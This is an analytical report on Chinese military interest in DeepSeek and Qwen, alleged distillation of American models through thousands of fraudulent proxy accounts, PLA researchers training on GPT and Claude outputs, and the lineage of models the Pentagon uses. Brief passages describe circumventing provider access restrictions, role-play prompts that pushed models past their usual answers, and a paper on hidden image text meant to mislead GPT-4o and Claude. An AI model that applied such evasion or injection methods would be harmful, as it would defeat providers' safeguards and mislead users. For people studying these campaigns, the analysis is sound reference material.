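PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Its supporters, who include researchers at NUDT and at a Chengdu institute that designs military aircraft, mainly cite its efficiency. One NUDT paper claims that DeepSeek's design takes about 40% less energy to train than GPT-4-class models for the same accuracy, and another article puts its size at about one-eighth of GPT-4's. OpenAI has published neither GPT-4's size nor the energy used to train it, so these comparisons rest on guesses. Other NUDT researchers think DeepSeek could be used in electronic warfare, where it would combine data from radar, satellites and drones into a single picture for the commander.

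Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The speed also matters little if nobody has checked whether the assessments were sound.

Writers at the Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy think DeepSeek's R1 is far too large for small unmanned vehicles. Cheung and Lau also relay a warning that the "more compact" V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes proposes dangerous actions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. V3 is actually the same size as R1, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so the critics may have had one of the small distilled models in mind. Evaluators at defence research institutes found that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network. They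 also criticised tests with too few cases.

Other analysts worry that because the weights are open, a foreign adversary can download them and look for inputs that produce bad answers, which is harder to do with a secret model. Supporters of wide deployment have proposed extra verification, traceable watermarks and stricter access controls, and most of them still want humans to keep authority over decisions. In Cheung and Lau's account, nobody in this debate argues for going back to an American model.

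### From American to Chinese base models

In 2024 Llama turned up often in Chinese military papers and patents. Since February 2025 the models that PLA buyers name have been overwhelmingly Chinese. This most likely reflects a real shift toward Chinese models, and there were good reasons for one. DeepSeek's models were strong, free and Chinese-made, and Beijing was pressing its institutions to buy domestic technology. Political suspicion of American models also played a part. In June 2024 researchers at China's main police university warned that ChatGPT could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

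The size of the shift from Llama to DeepSeek is harder to establish because the evidence for Llama comes from research papers and patents, while the evidence for DeepSeek comes mostly from tenders. None of the studies reports a PLA tender that named Llama, even in 2024, so tenders cannot show a decline in its use. An officer under orders to buy Chinese products would be unlikely to name an American model in a public notice, even if the unit's engineers were using one. DeepSeek also partly replaced other Chinese models, since ChatGLM was already in military products in 2023.

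Tenders are also a poor guide to what happened afterwards. McFaul and Bresnick accept that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption, which is a safer statement than their claim elsewhere that the PLA "is deploying" commercial Chinese models for military purposes. The PLA publishes these notices partly to attract companies outside its traditional supply base, so they probably under-represent the work of established arms makers.

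A Chinese model name in a tender does not guarantee a Chinese base model either. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen restricted Nvidia chips for modelling work with two models it called "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B". DeepSeek's only well-known model with 70 billion weights at the time was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3. An older DeepSeek model has 67 billion weights, but it dates from 2023 and would have been an odd choice. The laboratory was therefore most likely planning to work with weights that Meta had trained, six months after Meta had called any PLA use of its models unauthorised. McFaul and Bresnick do not draw this connection, and the tender does not prove that the laboratory ever ran the model.

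The same doubt applies to proposals to run DeepSeek on drones. The full models are much too large to run on a drone, so it would probably carry one of the small distilled versions, which are built on Qwen or Llama models. Even the full-sized Chinese models may have been trained on the outputs of American ones.

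## Chinese training on the outputs of American models

Three American security agencies have accused the makers of all five Chinese model families in the House committees' PLA notices of training on answers from American models. If the agencies are right, text written by GPT or Claude has shaped models that PLA units want to use, even if no PLA officer opened an account with an American company. Some Chinese military researchers have also queried American models themselves and trained small models on the answers. The accusations against the companies involve far more text, but most of the evidence is in the accusers' private records, while the military researchers described their work in their own papers.

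### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then picks one. In distillation, a developer runs one model, the teacher, on a large set of questions and adjusts the weights of another, the student, until it answers similarly. The student can learn more from each answer if the developer sees the teacher's probabilities and not just the chosen tokens.

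A developer who holds the teacher's weights sees all the probabilities and can train the student to match them. At each position in the text, training tries to reduce the quantity

L = −Σᵥ T(v) log S(v)

where v stands for each token in the vocabulary in turn, T(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and S(v) is the student's. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The developer adds up L over every position in every answer. (This is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.)

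A closed model typically returns only finished text. The developer then knows which token the teacher picked, y, but not how likely the alternatives were, and the quantity becomes

L = −log S(y)

Ordinary pretraining uses the same calculation, except that there the text comes mostly from people.

For example, if the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the first formula gives 0.76 and trains the student towards all three of the teacher's probabilities at once. The second gives 0.69 if the teacher's output is Canberra, 0.92 if it is Sydney and 2.30 if it is Melbourne. These values also average 0.76 over many outputs, so a developer who repeated the same question often enough could teach the student the same thing from text alone. Developers rarely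 collect that many answers to one question, so the student learns what the teacher usually outputs but much less about the probabilities the teacher assigned.

DeepSeek's distilled models became much better at hard reasoning problems by learning only from text. This result contradicts the position of MindStudio, an AI software company that reserves the word "distillation" for the first method and argues that training on finished text transfers style and tone but not capability.

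A closed model can also help by grading the student's answers during reinforcement learning, a method that neither formula describes. The student then learns to produce answers that the teacher grades highly, without copying the teacher's sentences.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they found

OpenAI began to complain privately about distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026 it made its case in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. In passages from a Reuters report printed by The News International, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to query American models and collect the answers automatically. It also said that accounts associated with those employees had reached the models through outside services that hid the origin of the requests. Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work.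 DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. The quoted passages do not specify how much text the accounts took.

Anthropic supplied numbers eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. (Google reported an attack of its own that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.)

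The charge against Alibaba was larger than the other three combined. In a letter of 10 June to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes the targets.

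| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

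Alibaba's alleged total averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. This helps explain why Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one narrow skill from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges, so it is hard to say how much a model could learn from a given number of them. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's would total about 29 billion tokens. That is only 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, but nearly seven times the amount it used to make its distilled Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek's own alleged total of 150,000 exchanges is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples in that distillation set. So few exchanges could not account for a leading model, but they might be enough to help with particular skills.

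Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The most persuasive detail is that when Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax wouldn't have needed 13 million exchanges just to compare its own model with Claude, although such a comparison could also explain the quick switch.

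None of this proves that a particular model was trained on the answers. Anthropic published totals and one approximate example of a prompt but not the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the counts. Counting must have been difficult, because Anthropic also reports that resellers mixed the suspicious traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

### From company complaints to government charges

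The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026. In a memo to government departments, its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, described "industrial-scale" campaigns run mainly from China through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). According to Asia Times, he also wrote that models made in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", a concession that later accusations tended to leave out. In a cable soon afterwards, the State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

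Moonshot became the main target in July, when it released a model called Kimi K3 and claimed world-class results on several tests. Within a week Kratsios had accused it of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). OpenAI was more cautious at first, with its president, Greg Brockman, calling K3 "pretty good" and saying it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Independent researchers complained that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3 that distillation would not explain (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). By 30 September OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry,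 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the broadest charge in a joint advisory on 8 September. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies accused: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, the start-up StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name). According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies believe the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory also lists the models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

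An official advisory that names companies and models carries more weight than a press release, but the agencies may be partly repeating the American companies' earlier accusations, since Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. The agencies also go further than the published evidence when they describe distillation, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six firms' development strategy. Billions of distilled tokens could improve a model considerably at the end of its training, but a company must still pretrain the model on trillions of others, and DeepSeek at least has described in detail how it did so.

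### The replies, and who gains from the accusations

Moonshot denied building K3 by distillation and attributed the model to its own innovations, according to Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. Most of the public responses have come from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington had already rejected the accusations in the spring, saying that China takes the protection of intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar.

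The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It said that the American charges "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry repeated the argument after the September advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that its spokesperson called distillation a neutral method used around the world and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The denial that Chinese companies distilled American models is a separate defence from the claim that everybody uses distillation.

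The ministry is right that American developers learn from Chinese models too. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 while fine-tuning a model called Inkling. But Moonshot publishes K2.5 for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids the use it complains about and does not serve customers in China. This difference matters more for deciding who broke an agreement than for tracing lineage. If Moonshot did train K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of what Inkling learned from K2.5 may have originally come from Claude.

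The ministry also argues that Chinese models now appear too soon after American ones for their makers to have relied on copying, but distillation can happen late in training. Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that it takes up only a small window of the training process, and thought the worries about it were largely overblown. A developer could pretrain a model over several months and then train it on the answers of a newly released rival model. The short gap between releases is therefore better evidence that Chinese companies can pretrain strong models than that they avoid distillation.

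Chinese legal scholar Han Shuo accepts that developers distil foreign models against their owners' terms. Han read the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found the clauses against distillation practically unenforceable, because copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does. Han proposes that Beijing let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object.

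The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well it could defend its lead against cheaper Chinese rivals. Government action against those rivals would help. Anthropic has also long supported American limits on chip exports to China, and in its February post it presents the campaigns as another reason for those limits. It also argues that recent Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, which counts of exchanges cannot establish. OpenAI's memo was equally political. Mahmood, in testimony to the committee that received it, gives its subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the whole campaign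 of accusations as a sign of American unease about Chinese open-source models.

These interests are a reason to doubt the conclusions more than the basic facts. A company about to sell shares gains little by falsely claiming that 25,000 fake accounts got past its defences, because investors would find an easily copied product less attractive. Some Chinese companies very probably collected answers from Claude and GPT in bulk, but it is unclear how much this improved their models.

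### Chinese models that called themselves Claude

A Chinese study, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, is sometimes cited as independent confirmation. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models who had made them, using role-play and other prompts designed to get past their usual answers. A program kept the prompts that worked and varied them, and a small OpenAI model judged the replies. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answered that OpenAI had created it, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max introduced itself as "Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic". Both scored 0.25 on the study's strict score, the share of attempts in which a model claimed to come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

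Sunny Cheung (2026) of the Jamestown Foundation writes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that the study shows that Chinese models were distilled from Western ones. Cheung adds that it supports a statement by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. But the researchers did not look for watermarks, which are hidden marks that a developer deliberately puts in a model's text. Their other results also make the test look unreliable.

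The base version of Llama 3.1-70B, an American model from Meta, had a strict score of 0.288, higher than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max and about the same as DeepSeek's R1, which scored 0.29. The comparable Qwen 2.5 base model scored 0.211. If the score measured distillation, Meta would have distilled more than Alibaba and about as much as DeepSeek. Lee and colleagues give the more innocent explanation that base models pick up other chatbots' answers from the public web. Later fine-tuning mostly teaches a model its own name, and the fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model scored zero.

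The test can also miss a model that was trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Microsoft's Phi-4 relied heavily on GPT's outputs, but its answers usually named Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI. The researchers suspect that Microsoft had carefully chosen the training examples about the model's identity. A Chinese company that wanted to hide its sources could do the same, so a negative result is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on OpenAI's outputs.

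Many of the prompts were also leading. A stricter score excludes replies to prompts that already contained identity-related words, and on that score DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.25 to 0.07 and R1 from 0.29 to 0.05. Most of their apparent confessions were therefore replies to leading prompts.

The study's second test compares answers instead of names. A model rated how closely each system's answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 of an earlier version of GPT-4o, while Llama scored 3.63 and Claude 3.74. These scores are weaker evidence of training on GPT-4o's outputs than they appear, because similarity scores barely differed between teacher and competitor in a case where the teacher is known. DeepSeek's distilled Llama, which was trained on R1's answers, scored 3.78 for similarity to R1 and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's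 o1-preview. R1 itself scored 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview, far higher than the models distilled from R1 scored for similarity to R1. Strong models probably give similar answers partly because they solve the problems correctly.

Qwen-Max's use of Claude's name is the hardest result to explain away. About a third of its positive cases under the strict score referred to Claude, often in wording very close to Claude's refusals, whereas Alibaba's smaller Qwen 2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. Chatbot text on the web in 2024 came overwhelmingly from ChatGPT, so Alibaba may well have used some of Claude's outputs more directly than by scraping the web. That suspicion is reasonable for one model in 2024, but it is not evidence about the campaign Anthropic alleges for 2026 or about Chinese models in general.

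### From a Chinese company to a PLA unit

For outputs of American models to reach the PLA through a company, the company must have trained a model on them and released it before the PLA unit obtained its copy. The dates rule this out in some cases. In January 2026, a PLA buyer was already asking for servers to run Qwen, but Anthropic dates Alibaba's campaign to April, May and early June, so the Qwen model that buyer had in mind could not have been trained on those 28.8 million exchanges. The PLA notice that mentions GLM is from October 2024, at or before the start of the period that the American agencies describe.

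The dates fit better for MiniMax. Anthropic says it followed the company's campaign from the collection of answers to the launch of the new model, all before 23 February 2026. The notice in which a PLA unit requested MiniMax, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models on an internal network dates from May, very probably of the same year. The unit wanted models for writing software and building agents, the same skills that MiniMax allegedly sought from Claude. This is the most complete path from an American model to a PLA request in the public record, but it depends on Anthropic's unpublished logs. The unit also only invited suppliers to comment, so the notice doesn't show that it ever received a MiniMax model.

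PLA buyers name DeepSeek's models more often than any other family, but Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign, so it is impossible to say which version could have benefited. The best evidence that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models is still its admission that its web data included text generated by OpenAI's models.

No one has shown that the PLA asked Chinese companies to train on the outputs of American models. Anthropic says only that foreign laboratories "can" pass what they extract to military and intelligence systems. The companies had an obvious commercial motive, and the PLA could download the resulting models.

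### Military researchers who used GPT and Claude themselves

Two accounts of the direct cases draw largely on the same papers, so they do not independently confirm each other. Cheung's came out on 30 July 2026. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) followed a day later and described a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers and shared the work with Reuters, which checked the literature and added about two dozen cases linked to the military.

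The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941, whose researchers wanted a model that could write short plain-language descriptions of computer code. Such descriptions help programmers maintain other people's software. According to the Reuters text in Aaj News, the researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had GPT-3.5 summarise code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Cheung attributes the paper to You Gang and colleagues and reports that they made a series of smaller models this way. They found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the trained model's summaries and GPT-3.5's.

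This is plausible for such a narrow task. Summarising code takes much less general knowledge than planning or intelligence analysis, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the paper appeared in 2025. Reuters also says that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process "sensitive military source code", but sending secret code to OpenAI would have caused the leak that the researchers started the project to prevent. They more likely trained the student model on code they could safely share, and meant to use that model on the sensitive code afterwards. Neither account shows that the unit put the model into service.

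It isn't clear what kind of unit this is. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung suggests it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because the PLA gives that force unit numbers beginning with 96. Both could be true if the Rocket Force has an intelligence unit in Beijing, but neither source makes that connection.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap Anthropic model, to write synthetic data for training a text classifier. A classifier only sorts text into categories, so it could acquire just a small part of Haiku's abilities. The researchers proposed using it for social media monitoring and content moderation, which are closer to censorship than to warfare.

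The authorship of this paper is uncertain. Cheung's text credits Jiang Biyi and colleagues, but the reference for them is a paper on attacks against models in military command systems. The same list includes a paper by Yin Zhaoyu and colleagues on classifying text with limited hardware, which fits the description much better. Three of Cheung's references seem to have been swapped, so it would be safer to check the Chinese original before citing the authors.

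Cheung describes a third case, from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. The researchers collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported that training on these answers greatly improved their own model.

Most of the other examples show no American ancestry. Distillation is also a standard way to shrink a large model so that it can run on a small computer, such as one on a drone that must analyse video on board after losing contact with its base. In 2024, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described distilling an image-processing model for this purpose. Neither Reuters nor Cheung identifies an American teacher model in this or similar projects, and in many of them the researchers may have shrunk a model of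 their own.

| Institution | Teacher | Student's task | American ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | Summarising code | Yes |
| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku | Classifying social media text | Yes |
| Xidian University and People's Armed Police laboratory | InstructGPT | Step-by-step reasoning | Yes |
| National University of Defense Technology | Larger image model | Analysing drone video | None shown |
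| Academy of Military Science | Larger image model | Recognising targets in simulated naval operations | None shown |
| China Electronics Technology Group | Large security model | Recognising faces on street cameras | None shown |

The figure of more than 80 papers and patents is therefore better evidence of how common distillation is in Chinese defence research than of how often its researchers use American models. Some of the papers don't involve a student model, such as one that tests whether text hidden in pictures of tanks and warships can mislead GPT-4o and Claude. Others study how to hide a student model's origin.

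Cheung argues that the papers show the minimum of what the PLA can do, since Chinese journals take a year or two to publish and the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. The delay is real, and researchers would have good reasons not to publish sensitive work, but the PLA's need for American teachers has also fallen since those experiments. A PLA unit that wants a code summariser in 2026 can download a DeepSeek or Qwen model, run it on its own network and train the student on its full output probabilities, without sending any code to the United States. Cheung finds that most Chinese research on distillation for public security already seems to use Chinese teachers. Any American influence on such a student would come through its Chinese teacher, and the student's makers might not know about it.

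## The models the Pentagon uses and what they were built from

NVIDIA, which agreed in May 2026 to supply AI for the US military's classified networks, trained its Nemotron 3 models partly on text generated by Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models. But the chatbots that most American military staff use come from Google, OpenAI and xAI, which disclose much less about how they train their models.

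### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Department of War opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first the only model was Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 the department added Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that officials intend for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The department credits Grok to Starshield AI, but the model family comes from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude until they fell out with the company.

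The department assigns each cloud system an Impact Level (IL) based on how sensitive its data is. All three chatbots have clearance for IL5, the highest level for unclassified data, including sensitive material that the department doesn't publish. IL6 covers secret data. IL7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department may therefore use different models for secret planning or intelligence work than the ones on GenAI.mil.

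Use of the platform grew quickly. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports more than a million users after two months. By June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". That is probably too high, because the Department of War (2026) counted 1.6 million people who had used the platform at all in its first six months. The September figure of more than 2 million users in a single week is a better guide to activity (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

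### Eight companies for the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI), NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Michael said it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner, and described using open-source suppliers as a new effort for the department.

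These agreements are weaker evidence of use than GenAI.mil's user counts. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising the details. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that it was unclear whether all of them had full authorisation to operate on the networks. The announcement also lists only companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle host models from many developers in their data centres, so an agreement with one of them doesn't show which models the department can use through it.

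### The exclusion of Anthropic

Claude was on the classified networks before any other model from GenAI.mil's original partners. It ran there through Palantir, a data-analysis company, as part of a set of tools called Maven. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused on 26 February. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended on 2 September.

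The government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries, but its use here is not evidence that Claude was built from a foreign model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national-security work.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in California called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The department can therefore keep removing Claude and can bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case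 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The exclusion may also have gaps. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

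### The closed models

| Model | Network | Evidence of use | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | Unclassified (IL5), since December 2025 | User counts | Closed, Google's own base model |
| ChatGPT Mil | Unclassified (IL5), since August 2026 | Official launch | Closed, OpenAI's own base model |
| Grok for Government | Unclassified (IL5), since August 2026 | Official launch | Closed, xAI's own base model |
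| Claude | Classified, through Palantir | In use before the ban | Closed, Anthropic's own base model |
| Nemotron | Classified, under the May agreement | Agreement with NVIDIA only | Open weights, detailed reports |
| Reflection's models | Classified, under the May agreement | Agreement with Reflection only | Not established |

The four developers of closed models pretrain their base models from scratch. There is no public evidence that any of these models started from Chinese weights. The developers describe their training data only in broad terms, such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic data, so outsiders can't check which models generated the synthetic part. The name "ChatGPT Mil" also doesn't identify a particular version of GPT.

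A company with one of the world's best models has little reason to use a weaker Chinese model to teach it difficult reasoning. But it might still use a free Chinese model for bulk work such as rewording billions of web pages, as NVIDIA did.

### Who wrote Nemotron's pretraining text

NVIDIA publishes Nemotron 3's weights, much of its training data and technical reports. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion weights, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) one with 120.6 billion. NVIDIA pretrained both itself on 25 trillion tokens, so neither starts from a Chinese model's weights, but Chinese models generated a good deal of the training text.

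The largest contribution came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small Alibaba model that is cheap to run. NVIDIA used five prompts to have it rework Common Crawl pages, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. If NVIDIA trained on each token once, these tokens made up about 8% of Nano's pretraining data, but the true share depends on how heavily NVIDIA weighted them. Qwen models also translated foreign web pages in the corpus into English, revised Wikipedia articles and rewrote all the Python code that NVIDIA had newly collected. Super reuses Nano's data mixture, with some additions.

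Most of a reworded page's content still comes from the person who wrote the original. Qwen generated the new wording and could have dropped or distorted a point, but it needed to add few facts.

Qwen's own knowledge mattered much more in a collection of science problems. NVIDIA gave a larger model, Qwen3-235B, a passage from an advanced scientific text and had it write a graduate-level question that made sense without the passage. The same model then answered the question without seeing the passage again. This process produced 4.3 million worked examples, or about 31.7 billion tokens.

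That is close to the 29 billion tokens that Alibaba would have collected from Claude in the campaign Anthropic alleges, if the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens. NVIDIA may therefore have trained on about as much text from Alibaba's model as Alibaba allegedly took from Claude. The difference is that Alibaba had published its model for others to use, and NVIDIA reported using it.

### Chinese teachers in fine-tuning

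NVIDIA fine-tuned Nano on more than 18 million examples generated by American and Chinese models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generated the answers to competition mathematics problems and the reasoning for science questions. DeepSeek's R1 generated solutions to programming problems. Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K2 generated examples of tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer.

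For Super, NVIDIA used newer teacher models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, to update the mathematics, programming and science examples. It also used MiniMax models to generate examples of agents searching the web and developing software. Chinese models therefore replaced GPT-OSS for some of the work it had done for Nano, but GPT-OSS still generated much of Super's new data.

| Text | Teacher | Amount | Used for |
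|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded web pages | Qwen | 2.1 trillion tokens | Nano and Super |
| Graduate-level science problems | Qwen | 31.7 billion tokens | Nano and Super |
| Multiple-choice questions with worked answers | Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6 billion tokens | Super |
| Customer-service conversations with software tools | Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS | 279,116 conversations | Super |
| Code for NVIDIA's chips | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS | 100,000 examples | Super |
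| Command-line tasks | Mainly DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84,864 examples | Super |
| Python problems and solutions | GPT-OSS | About 15 million problems | Super |

NVIDIA doesn't give separate totals for Kimi or MiniMax, so the teacher models can't all be ranked by how much text they generated. But Qwen is clearly the largest Chinese source.

To test what one of these datasets added, NVIDIA trained a nearly finished version of Nano on another 100 billion tokens, including 1 billion from the multiple-choice questions that Qwen wrote and DeepSeek-V3 answered. Nano's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 77.22 to 77.51, and its score on a 2024 school mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, which is one more problem out of 30. These gains are small enough that chance could explain part of them. The dataset is also a tiny fraction of the text written by Chinese models, so the experiment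 can't show how different Nemotron would be without any of that text.

### A Chinese model as the grader

Qwen also influenced Nemotron without writing any of its training text. During reinforcement learning, NVIDIA needed a model to judge which of two answers was more helpful. It made this grader by training Qwen3-235B further, mainly on examples that people had already rated. For each pair of answers, the grader gave both a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and then a ranking from 1 to 6, where 1 meant that the first answer was far better. NVIDIA rewarded the grader by the formula

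R = −10F − |P₁ − G₁| − |P₂ − G₂| − |Pᵣ − Gᵣ|

where P₁ and P₂ are the grader's scores for the two answers, Pᵣ is its ranking, and the three G values are the correct ones from the rated examples. F is 1 if the grader's reply has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. If the raters scored the two answers 5 and 2, and the grader scores them 4 and 2 but gets the ranking and format right, the reward is −1. A perfect match earns 0, the maximum.

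NVIDIA then trained Nemotron to write answers that this grader scored highly. Training the grader to match the ratings in the examples should replace some of Qwen's original preferences. But the ratings cover a limited set of questions, and on unfamiliar ones the grader may still score answers as Qwen would. None of the grader's weights end up in Nemotron. However, NVIDIA publishes the grader separately as Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, so a model with "Nemotron" in its name can still contain Chinese weights.

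### Political text and possible traces of Claude

NVIDIA noticed that some of the teacher models used to create its fine-tuning data occasionally wrote text that favoured particular political entities or promoted "nationalistic narratives". It doesn't identify these models. It removed examples that contained phrases such as "our nation", "our party" or "our values". This kind of filter would miss a slanted account of a subject such as a territorial dispute if the account used neutral language. Most of the fine-tuning examples involve mathematics, code or software tools, where such a slant would rarely come up.

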